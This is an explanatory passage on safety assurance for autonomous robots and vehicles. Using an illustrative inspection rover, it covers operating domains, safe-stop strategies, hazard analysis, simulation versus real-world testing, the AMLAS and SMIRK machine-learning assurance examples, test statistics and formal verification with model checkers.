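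The permitted chance per encounter also depends on how busy the plant is. If a maintenance shutdown brings in contractors and the rover encounters ten people an hour, the limit falls to 1 in 10 million. The encounter rate is an assumption about the rover's workplace, so it belongs in the description of the operating domain.

### Describing where the robot may work

Under the York guidance, engineers first write down what the robot does on its own. An office robot may carry parcels by itself but rely on a person to load them. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends defining each task, which could include listing its inputs and outputs, its step-by-step behaviour and the ways it might fail. For the rover, "patrol the plant" might become "drive along these six routes, photograph these gauges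 and return to the charger". Opening doors is then outside its task, so the engineers need not analyse it.

The next step is to define the operating domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules for cars require it to cover geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the car will meet. The rover's equivalent would list the routes, floor surfaces, light levels, dust, and the people and vehicles that share the aisles. The list should also include things unrelated to the patrol that the rover may still meet, such as a visitor's guide dog.

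It is hard to choose how detailed the description of the operating domain should be. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain includes "walls". Some walls are translucent, and a laser scanner may not detect them, so the description has to specify the material. Similarly, the description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area has to list "children" and "adults" separately. But each distinction multiplies the number of combinations to analyse. Ten features with three possible values each already give 59,049 combinations, too many to analyse one by one.

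Engineers then describe scenarios within the domain. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot and an office worker in a corridor. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, such as the robot and the worker approaching the same blind corner from different sides and one of them arriving first. To validate the scenarios, Hawkins and colleagues recommend reviews by experienced people from a range of backgrounds, simulations that show the reviewers what the written descriptions mean, and comparison with data from robots in operation. If a software engineer is already reviewing the rover's scenarios, adding a night-shift cleaner would probably help more than adding a second software engineer.

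### Recognising the edge

A limit is useful only if the robot can tell when it has reached that limit. Often the robot has no sensor for the relevant condition and must use a substitute. In one of the York examples, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, and its developers use the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the limit, so using that switch as the signal errs on the safe side. If the rover's domain excludes icy floors and the rover has no ice detector, it could treat any floor below 3 °C as icy.

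Substituting a simpler limit can also be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, but uses a single wind limit of 12 km/h instead. This is safe only if strong gusts are rare enough when the wind is below 12 km/h. They may not be rare enough near tall buildings, so the safety case would need wind measurements from where the drone flies.

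Under the guidance, engineers examine four situations: the robot approaches the edge from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and comes back in. They check each for three kinds of error, which makes twelve combinations. The robot might detect the edge too early or too late, detect an edge that is not there or miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Errors of duration are easy to overlook. If the floor temperature hovers around 3 °C, the rover might start and stop every few seconds, which would confuse anyone trying to walk past. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the rover stops work at 3 °C and resumes only at 5 °C.

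Even perfect recognition does not always keep the robot inside its domain, because something like a flash flood can put a car outside it before the car can react. The robot therefore needs a strategy for operating where nobody has shown it to be safe. The simplest strategy is to go back, as a robot submarine that has sunk too deep can do by rising. A car in a blizzard cannot change the weather, so it needs another way to reduce the risk. Engineers can prepare by listing how conditions just outside the domain differ from those inside and looking for the hazards that result. Hawkins and colleagues admit that this covers only conditions somebody has imagined.

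### Where stopping is safe and where it is not

For road vehicles, the usual strategy is to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, contains two definitions of the term. In January it was a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June it was a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. The later definition is easier to test, since anyone can see whether a car has stopped, but a stopped car may still be in a very dangerous place.

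Stopping suits the rover because it moves slowly, needs no power to stay where it is, and has no fast traffic behind it. The engineers still have to check for places where stopping could cause harm, such as fire exits, forklift routes and areas where heat or fumes could damage the rover. They can mark these on its map as places where it must not stop if it can still move.

A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. A driver at 70 miles per hour covers 31 metres every second, and may need several seconds to realise that the car ahead is stationary. Hawkins and colleagues class even an unnecessary stop at a roundabout as potentially hazardous, because the car behind may run into it. A car therefore often has to keep driving for a while before it can stop safely, and needs working sensors, steering and power to do so. Under draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car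 should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, but it may stop in its lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the car can still do.

The rules differ on how much a car must be able to do. The international standard on such manoeuvres, from ISO (2024), classifies several types but contains test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop in lane. China's mandatory standard of July 2026 goes further for Level 3 cars, which rely on a person to take over when asked. If the person does not, the car must be capable of changing lanes on its way to a minimum-risk condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the UN rules, manufacturers need not report a car that reached the required condition in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop, according to SAE's *ADS*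 (2026), a proposal about the reporting rules. A company that counts only failures to stop could therefore miss stops that endanger people.

A drone is a harder case because it needs power to stay still. If it cuts its motors 50 metres up, it hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, the same speed as the car on the fast road. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs out. Landing is better, but it requires a clear place to land and a way to recognise one. The York guidance mentions a drone that a storm blows out to sea, where landing, its normal response, may mean losing the aircraft.

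No single minimal risk condition suits every fault. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of conditions to handle different kinds of damage. The rover could return to its charger if only its camera fails, pull in to the side of the aisle if it can no longer work out its position on the map, and stop where it is if it can no longer detect people. Each step down the hierarchy leaves the rover in a worse place but depends on fewer working parts. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed separate terms for the "attainable" condition, which the vehicle can reach given its constraints, and the "expected" one. That distinction is useful in a safety case because a claim that the rover "will reach a safe place" may be true most of the time but not if its steering jams.

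The guidance also allows a robot to continue its task after some faults, within a "reduced operating domain" that has tighter limits. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can continue at low speed to a place where people can get off safely.

### From decisions to hazardous scenarios

Once engineers have written down the domain and scenarios, they can look for what might go wrong. McDermid and colleagues think engineers can realistically do this only one scenario at a time, because the surroundings of most autonomous robots are too complex for a single general list of hazards. The York method starts by breaking a scenario into steps. The rover's scenario starts when it sets off down an aisle and ends when it reaches the next gauge. At some points in between, the rover needs information, which the engineers phrase as yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is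 a person in the planned path. At other points it has to choose whether to continue, slow down, go round or stop.

For each choice, the engineers then combine what is really there, what the robot's model of the world contains, and what the robot decides. The table below adapts an example by Hawkins and colleagues to the rover.

| Person in the path? | Person in the rover's model? | Decision | Outcome |
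|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Collision, probably less severe |
| Yes | Yes | Go round at a safe distance | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | No collision, but the rover may block the aisle |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Unnecessary stop; the rover may block the aisle |
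| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

In the first two rows, the rover correctly detects the person but still hits them. This could happen if its developers gave too much weight to finishing the patrol on time, or if its planning relies on people always stepping aside, which a fitter with both hands on a valve will not do. Doing nothing also counts as a decision. In one of the York examples, an insulin pump correctly detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but does not change the dose.

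The team then writes each dangerous combination as a hazardous scenario in a fixed form that gives what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision. An example is "The rover is following its route, a person is kneeling in its path, and the rover keeps its speed and direction." The form leaves out the robot's model of the world because an error in that model is only one possible cause. The first and fifth rows of the table therefore lead to the same hazardous scenario, which stops a team from closing the hazard after only improving the cameras.

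Engineers also consider how bad the outcome could be. A robot that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones, and a wet floor can make any collision worse because the robot can't brake as well.

The method is limited because the table considers only one person and one decision at a time. Going round the fitter is "safe" only if nobody is standing on the other side, and adding a second person can easily turn one row into four. Some accidents also develop from a series of reasonable decisions. For example, the rover and a cleaner might stop for each other, then both set off again at the same moment. Simulating whole scenarios can catch some of these cases. The 2021 white paper would also widen the search to "ethical hazards" that injure nobody. For the rover, an example would be managers starting to use its camera to watch the staff.

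### Turning hazards into requirements

The list of hazardous scenarios is the starting point for what the York guidance calls the safe operating concept. This concept contains the definition of "sufficiently safe", the requirements that control each hazardous scenario, and any reduced operating domains. The requirements describe behaviour that can be observed from outside the robot, and components are chosen later. The guidance recommends writing the requirements in fixed sentence patterns to avoid ambiguity. One example requires a robot to sound a warning if anyone is nearby while it moves.

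A warning will not protect a fitter who wears ear defenders, so the rover needs a requirement about speed as well: it shall always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path. If *v* is its speed, *t* the time it takes to react and *a* its braking deceleration, the distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

The rover must detect a stationary person from further away than *d*, and from further still if the person may be walking towards it. If a wet floor halves *a*, the second term doubles. The requirement therefore holds only if the assumption about the floor is correct. Hawkins and colleagues insist that engineers document and validate such assumptions in the safety case.

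### How complete is the list?

The York argument includes the claim that the engineers have identified all hazardous scenarios. Nobody can show that this is literally true in an open environment, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody could list every scenario for a city street. They support the claim indirectly, with evidence that the analysis covered every decision point and every relevant part of the domain, plus an independent review or further simulation. The UN rules set a less demanding standard. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, regulators will probably audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". This standard is easier to defend, but an injury from an unforeseeable encounter still counts against the rover's target.

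Trials can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose engineers record *n* encounters, sort them by type, and find that *n*₁ types occurred exactly once. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is then about *n*₁/*n*, a standard statistical result called the Good–Turing estimate. In 2,000 hours the rover would have about 10,000 encounters. If 20 types occurred only once, about 1 in 500 further encounters would be of a new type.

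That is 10,000 times the permitted rate of injury. Even if the rover handled every known type of encounter perfectly, it would meet the target only if it injured someone in no more than 1 in 10,000 of the encounters that nobody had anticipated. The estimate assumes that the trial resembles later operation, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into types. If they label everything "person near path", they will find no new types and learn nothing. Still, adding scenarios to the list will probably not be enough. The rover also needs requirements that apply even when it does not recognise the type of encounter, such as slowing down near anything it cannot identify.

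## Evidence from tests, simulation and training data

Engineers need evidence that the rover meets its requirements, and most of that evidence comes from tests. They can test the rover in simulation, at a test site, or under supervision in the plant, and each setting supports different claims.

| Setting | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software behaves in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, floors and people behave like the simulated ones |
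| Test site | How the complete robot brakes, steers and detects dummies or briefed staff | How people behave when nobody has told them about a test |
| Supervised trial in the real place | Which encounters occur there, and how the robot handles the common ones | Rare events, and what would happen without the supervisor |

Physical tests are too slow to provide all the evidence a safety case needs. According to *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of robot testing, engineers can run only a limited number a day, and no two runs have identical conditions. But simulators model friction, wear and sensor errors badly. Some tests combine physical and simulated settings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions "shadow deployment", in which a new system runs in the real place while another system stays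 in control. For the rover, a person could push a cart carrying the rover's sensors around the plant. This would test whether the sensors detect people, but not how people react to a machine that drives itself.

A safety case can use each setting to check assumptions made in the one before. The rover's engineers might measure its braking on dry and wet floors at the test site and put the results into the simulator. They then simulate several thousand encounters, choose a few dozen, and write down the predicted stopping distances before staging the same encounters at the site. If the measured distances match the predictions, the engineers have a reason to trust the simulator's predictions for similar encounters they did not stage. They then use a trial in the plant to check whether the simulated encounters resemble the real ones. The trial needs its own safety argument, which will depend heavily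 on a supervisor with a stop button.

A single test can also be partly real and partly simulated, so *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) classifies six parts of a test separately: the surroundings, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its position, the vehicle's motion and brakes, and the computer that runs the software. If the rover stops for a cardboard cut-out of a fitter on a real floor, the test is good evidence about its brakes but poor evidence about whether it recognises people.

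### How far to trust a simulator

A simulator can miss a failure that would happen in reality, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call "false confidence", or show one that would not, which they call a "false alarm". False confidence is more dangerous because the missed failure can injure someone, whereas a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured both errors on a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers from camera images. They searched for patches of image noise that would make the robot leave its track. They then tried 60 of these patches on the physical robot and twice each in the simulator, for a total of 120 comparisons.

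| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot failed, the real one also failed in 95% of cases (58 of 61). But only 67% of the real robot's failures (58 of 86) also occurred in simulation. After a clean simulated run, the real robot still left the track in 47% of cases (28 of 59).

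These figures come from one robot and one network, and the disturbances were meant to cause failures, so the figures do not show how often the robot would fail in ordinary use. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the difference between the two errors matters for a safety case because it makes a pass in simulation weak evidence that the robot is safe, although a failure there is still a good reason to fix it.

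*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports 429 simulated tests of an early obstacle-avoidance program. The robot reached its goal safely in only 40.3% of them. The industrial practitioners questioned for the study had little or no concern about the gap between simulation and reality, though one would still repeat tests in the real world. Their confidence is reasonable when the aim is to expose a bad prototype, but it would not justify using simulated runs without failures as evidence of safety.

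To use such runs, a developer has to show that the simulator is credible for the particular claim. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, considers whether engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality, and whether that gap changes the conclusion of the test. If the rover's simulated floor gives 20% more grip than the real one, the simulated braking distance is a sixth too short. This error changes the result only in encounters where the rover stops with little room to spare, so those are the ones to repeat physically.

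Checking a simulation against the real robot requires enough runs of each. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compares twenty simulated runs with twenty real ones in each condition, and counts them as consistent if the 95% interval for the difference between their average scores includes zero. This test is easy to pass with so few runs. If the simulated robot succeeded 15 times and the real one only 10, the interval would still include zero. For a safety case, it would be better to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and require the whole interval to lie within that limit. The paper also compares the stage at which runs fail, which is useful because simulated and real robots can succeed equally often but fail in different ways.

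Engineers also have to check what the simulator counts as a success. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that gets credit for inserting a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, if a simulator recorded a success whenever the rover touched nobody, it would count encounters in which a fitter had to jump out of the way as successes.

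Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as image quality together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. A developer who buys a simulator with lifelike images therefore still has to check that its results match physical runs.

### Which situations to test

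Even a perfect simulator can rarely be run on every combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather, with eight levels of obstruction. They want developers to find the gaps in coverage and explain why each is tolerable.

Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of combinations. It aims to include every pair of values in at least one test. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used it to cut 2,430 combinations to 25 for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, the rover might fail to detect someone kneeling behind a pipe in dim light, even though it detects people when only one or two of those conditions apply.

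Reviewers should also check that the tests include every pair of conditions. Borg and colleagues describe their 25 tests as complete, but six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each test includes only one of them. The construction worker, for example, never walks straight towards the car.

Rare events need more tests than their frequency would suggest. Suppose, as an illustration, that steam half hides the person in one of the rover's encounters in 1,000. A sample of 30,000 ordinary encounters would contain only about 30 of these. Engineers can instead simulate 3,000 encounters in steam and then weight the result. If the rover misses the person in 30 of them, or 1 in 100, steam adds

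1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

to the overall chance of a miss per encounter. The weight is as important as the test result. If steam really occurs in 1 encounter in 100, it adds ten times as much. The engineers therefore need records from the plant to support the weight.

Engineers can also search for failures, as Sohail and colleagues did with a program that concentrated noise on the parts of the image that most influence the steering. In a typical run, 70% of the disturbances it found made the simulated robot fail, compared with 54% for an unguided search. These percentages measure how well the search finds failures, not how often the robot would fail at work. A safety case should therefore use search results to find hazards and a weighted or representative sample to estimate failure rates.

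### Why learned components need other evidence

In conventional software, a reviewer can follow a requirement to the lines of code that implement it and then to the tests of those lines. For example, if a rover must slow down within two metres of a person, a line of code compares its distance from the person with two metres.

A learned component has no line of code for recognising a kneeling fitter. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters, which are numbers set automatically during training. The surrounding code would look the same if the network had been trained on different images. Code review can still find mistakes in how the program loads an image or passes on a result, but it cannot show that the network recognises people. Developers therefore have to trace each requirement to the data meant to teach the network to meet it. Borg and colleagues published a table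 that does this for SMIRK.

The car industry divides the work in a similar way. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional parts of a vehicle, while a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the AI system and its models. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts with a safety argument and requirements for the AI, then continues with data management and model development.

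AMLAS, the University of York's method, goes through six stages. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented camera system for the rover.

| Stage | What developers do | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which of the robot's safety requirements the component must help to meet | The camera system must find people in the rover's path |
| Requirements | Turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Locate a person to within 20 cm, in any posture and in the dimmest permitted light |
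| Data | Specify, collect and check three separate sets of data | Images from the rover's height, on all its routes, that include kneeling people |
| Training | Create several models, choose one and record the reasons | Accept a model that stops more often for shadows because it misses fewer people |
| Verification | Test the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen | A second team photographs new people in awkward places |
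| Deployment | Install the model, test the whole robot and plan for the model's errors | If a person vanishes from a few images, assume that the person is still there |

Developers train models on the first of the three data sets and compare them on the second. They do not see the third, the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues want the team that collects it to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. If developers knew the difficult cases, they could train the model to handle those particular images without fixing the general weakness.

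The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. One system for predicting kidney failure appeared very accurate, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men, so its results might be worse for women. The labels that people attach to the data must also be accurate. In a study of eye scans, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements over a label than when they took a majority vote.

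Each stage of AMLAS produces documents and a part of the argument in GSN. Developers may verify a model with tests, mathematical proof or both. Like the York guidance for whole robots, AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. It deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. The choice of reward influences which situations the robot explores, so the data and training stages overlap. The adaptation uses a delivery vehicle as its example and leaves evidence from a physical robot to future work.

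### SMIRK, a published example

An independent team tried out AMLAS on SMIRK, an emergency braking system that works only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

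Borg and colleagues had eight simulated pedestrians to work with. They used three for training, two for internal tests and three for verification, so that the network could not pass by recognising a familiar figure. Engineers who had not developed the network ran the verification, on 208,884 images. The main results were:

| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
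| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. For the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, but the results use a limit of 3%. The complete component, at 2.3%, meets only the 3% limit.

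The extra misses were spread unevenly across the three figures. Across all distances, missed images of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while those of the adult woman rose only from 74 to 87. The adults in the training data wore casual or office clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected the worker as unfamiliar. This would be a serious weakness in an industrial plant, where most people wear work clothes. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK also ignores it for the rest of the encounter, even if the rejection was wrong.

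In the 25 tests of the whole system with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car, which could not stop in time. These collisions happened even though the network met its requirement, which is why AMLAS also includes tests of the complete system.

SMIRK's safety case is valuable because anyone can inspect it, including its weak points. But Borg and colleagues set its pass marks for a vehicle with a driver. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, so a rover without a driver would need much stricter pass marks. They also warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

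### Robots driven end to end

SMIRK's network only locates pedestrians, so engineers can compare its output with their true positions. In an end-to-end system, a learned model turns camera images directly into steering and speed. If the model doesn't output a list of detected people, engineers can't check a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. They can still test how the robot drives, but failures are harder to diagnose.

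*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving systems consists mostly of benchmark scores. The method in *DriveSafer* (2026), for example, reduced catastrophic failures on the NAVSIM driving benchmark by 48%, but it has not yet been tested on a real vehicle. A benchmark score also can't give the failure rate on a particular site, because the benchmark's scenes weren't chosen to match that site.

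Some of these models also follow instructions in ordinary language, which creates a new hazard because a passenger may tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents argument patterns for this kind of system and applies them to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator. One pattern is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and another is for arguing that it carries out safe ones. The patterns cover nine situations, such as overtaking and changing lanes. They fill a gap, but the top claim applies only inside the simulator. Coverage is also harder to show than for SMIRK, because people can phrase the same dangerous instruction in countless ways.

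If engineers cannot divide the model into parts, they can examine its development piece by piece instead. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) does this for end-to-end driving by examining the people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment involved. This should catch careless work, but evidence about a model's development is less direct than evidence about its behavior.

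A company that buys its model from a supplier may not even have that evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that companies that put large language models in vehicles may have no access to the models' internal characteristics. Without records of the training data, they cannot complete the data stage of AMLAS. The paper also finds that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. It identifies slow responses as a hazard because they can delay steering.

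Several researchers therefore want the safety claim to depend on something smaller than the whole model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes verifying such end-to-end models with current tools as infeasible. It proposes that a large model interpret the scene and the task, and that a separate module choose the final action using that interpretation and simple measurements, such as distances to obstacles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly recommends enlarging the part of a system that engineers can specify and check independently, rather than trying to verify ever larger models. This is probably the best approach available now for a rover driven by an end-to-end model. Tests of the large model would still be useful because they show how often the other protections have to work.

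### The rover's 30,000 encounters

Engineers can measure how often a robot misses people without understanding how its software works. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the rover's safety case includes the claim that the rover misses a person in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, where a miss means failing to detect the person early enough to stop. The rover's target is an injury in at most 2 in 10 million encounters, so other protections, such as a separate guard, must prevent injury in all but 1 in 500 misses. Testing the injury rate directly would take about 15 million encounters.

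If the true chance of a miss is *p* and encounters are independent, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/10,000, the engineers need the number of encounters at which this chance falls to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

They therefore need about 30,000 independent, representative encounters without a miss to support the claim at 95% confidence. At five encounters an hour, one rover would need 6,000 hours, or 250 days of continuous operation.

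"95% confidence" means that a rover that misses at least 1 person in 10,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a rover that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the rover was to be good enough before the test.

Engineers cannot confirm from the rover's own records that it missed no one, because a rover that fails to detect someone does not record an encounter. They need a separate record, such as video from fixed cameras that people review. They also have to define a miss before the test, or they will be tempted to excuse awkward cases afterwards. A plan that tolerates one miss needs about 47,400 encounters, and the engineers must choose it at the start.

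Encounters are independent if each one gives the rover a fresh chance to fail. Suppose the engineers simulate 300 different encounters 100 times each, changing only the colour of the wall. If the colour makes no difference, the 30,000 runs count as only 300 independent encounters, which can support a miss rate no lower than about 1 in 100. Similarly, more than 200,000 of SMIRK's verification images contain a pedestrian, but they come from 1,848 simulated walks by three figures. If a network's weakness is a certain style of clothing, those images amount to only three independent tests of it.

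"Representative" means the test contains the same mix of encounters as the plant. Suppose the rover misses 1 in 1,000 kneeling people and nobody else, and that one encounter in ten is with someone kneeling. Its overall miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. If only one test encounter in 100 involves a kneeling person, the test includes 300 of them, and the rover has a 74% chance of passing instead of 5%. Even a representative test provides weaker evidence about a group than about the average. It would include 3,000 kneeling people, which is enough to support a claim that the rover misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of them, but not a lower rate.

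Simulated encounters count in full only if the simulator reveals every real miss. If it revealed two out of three, as in the experiment by Sohail and colleagues, 30,000 clean simulated encounters would support a miss rate of 1.5 in 10,000. That correction is uncertain because the rover's simulator could reveal quite a different proportion of misses.

Tuning on the test set invalidates the inference even when the encounters are perfect. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the software, each with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and test each on its own 30,000 encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing the same encounters is a different problem, because engineers who know which ones caused misses can adjust the software until those misses disappear. They should keep the old encounters to check that a repair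 worked, but they need 30,000 new ones to support the original claim for the repaired software. Collecting those would take a single rover another 250 days.

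## Evidence from formal verification

A rover that had to face 30,000 new encounters after every repair would spend most of its life in tests, so engineers also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the number of tests. Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually by software, that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. A proof covers everything the model can do, including sequences that nobody thought to test. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues) distinguishes verification, which compares a system with its requirements, from validation, which confirms that the system behaves as intended in the place where it works. A safety case needs both, because a correct proof about an inaccurate model gives little evidence about the real robot.

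### Three methods of proof

In model checking, engineers describe the software as a finite set of states with steps between them, and a program explores every state the model can reach to check that a required property holds. If a state breaks the property, the program can usually show the steps that led to it. The main difficulty is the number of states. One model of the nuclear robot described below has only six variables: location, battery charge, latest radiation reading, mode, speed, and whether an operator has sent a command. These can combine in 38,178 ways. Most of the combinations are unreachable, but every new variable multiplies the total.

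Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each step and calculates, for example, the chance that a mission succeeds. Theorem proving uses symbols instead of a list of states. A proof that a robot stops in time can treat its speed and braking as variables, so the result holds for all values that meet the stated conditions.

| Method | What a pass lets the safety case claim | Main limitation |
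|---|---|---|
| Model checking | No behaviour of the model breaks the property | The number of states may be too large to explore |
| Probabilistic model checking | In the model, the chance of an event is below a given figure | The answer is only as good as the probabilities that engineers put in |
| Theorem proving | The property holds for all values that meet the assumptions | People often have to guide the proof |

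A robot's design affects which verification methods engineers can use. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* notes that decisions made by an explicit software "agent" are likely to be easier to verify than those made by machine learning. It also recommends using the strongest methods on the most critical components, so engineers can prove properties of the rover's decision to stop without proving anything about its camera system.

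### A nuclear robot with three modes

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of model checking to a hypothetical robot in a nuclear store. The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. A "safety wrapper", a layer of software between the navigation program and the motors, intercepts every command and keeps the robot in one of three modes.

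| Mode | Cause | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Radiation is at a safe level | Drives at full speed and accepts commands from the operator |
| Caution | Radiation exceeds a first threshold | Continues more slowly and ignores such commands |
| Emergency Retrieval | Radiation exceeds a second threshold | Stops and waits for people to fetch it |

The team drew the wrapper in RoboChart, a diagram notation for robot software. A tool translated the diagram into CSP, a mathematical language for processes that exchange events, and the model checker FDR explored the resulting 209 states. The check showed that the wrapper is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same responses, and free of deadlock, so it never reaches a state where it can do nothing more.

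These are useful properties, but neither concerns radiation. A wrapper that sped the robot up near a radioactive source could have both. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore specify six more, including that each reading leads to the right speed command and that Emergency Retrieval mode has no exit. They publish FDR results only for determinism and deadlock.

The check on speed commands compares the wrapper with a specification that permits a command for full speed after a safe reading, reduced speed after a warning, and zero speed after a critical reading. FDR makes the comparison in the "traces" model, where a trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. The wrapper passes if the specification allows every one of its traces, so it would fail if it commanded full speed after a critical reading. However, it would pass if it received a critical reading and then did nothing, because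 the reading on its own is the start of a permitted sequence. The check therefore shows that no forbidden sequence occurs, but it does not show that the wrapper ever sends the command to stop.

The deadlock result partly makes up for this. After a critical reading, the specification permits only the stop command next, so a wrapper that passes the traces check and cannot deadlock must offer that command. Determinism also matters, because FDR's definition of it excludes endless internal activity that would hold the command back. The safety case should therefore cite all three results together. Even then, these checks do not measure time, so a wrapper that waited an hour before stopping the robot would pass.

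### A formula that does not match its description

FDR does not model probability, so the team built a second model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. In this model, the robot has a 1% chance of straying into a forbidden zone on each move. If it does not stray, the next reading is safe in 90% of cases, at warning level in 8% and critical in 2%. Over the four moves of a mission, the chance of straying is about 3.9%. It would be nearly 8% if the true figure were 2% per move, and PRISM cannot determine which input is right.

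The properties for PRISM include this one:

`P>=1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]`

Here `rad=1` means that the latest reading is at warning level, `sw=1` that the robot is in Caution mode, `F` "at some point" and `P>=1` "with probability 1". The formula therefore means that, with probability 1, a mission includes a moment when the reading is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is false in their model, because about 63% of missions finish with only safe readings (0.99 × 0.90 for each of four moves, or 0.891⁴).

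In a more radioactive building, the formula would be too weak. If every mission produced several warnings, it would be true even if the wrapper reacted to only one of them. A formula that matches the description is

`P>=1 [ G ( (rad=1 & sw=0) => F (sw=1) ) ]`

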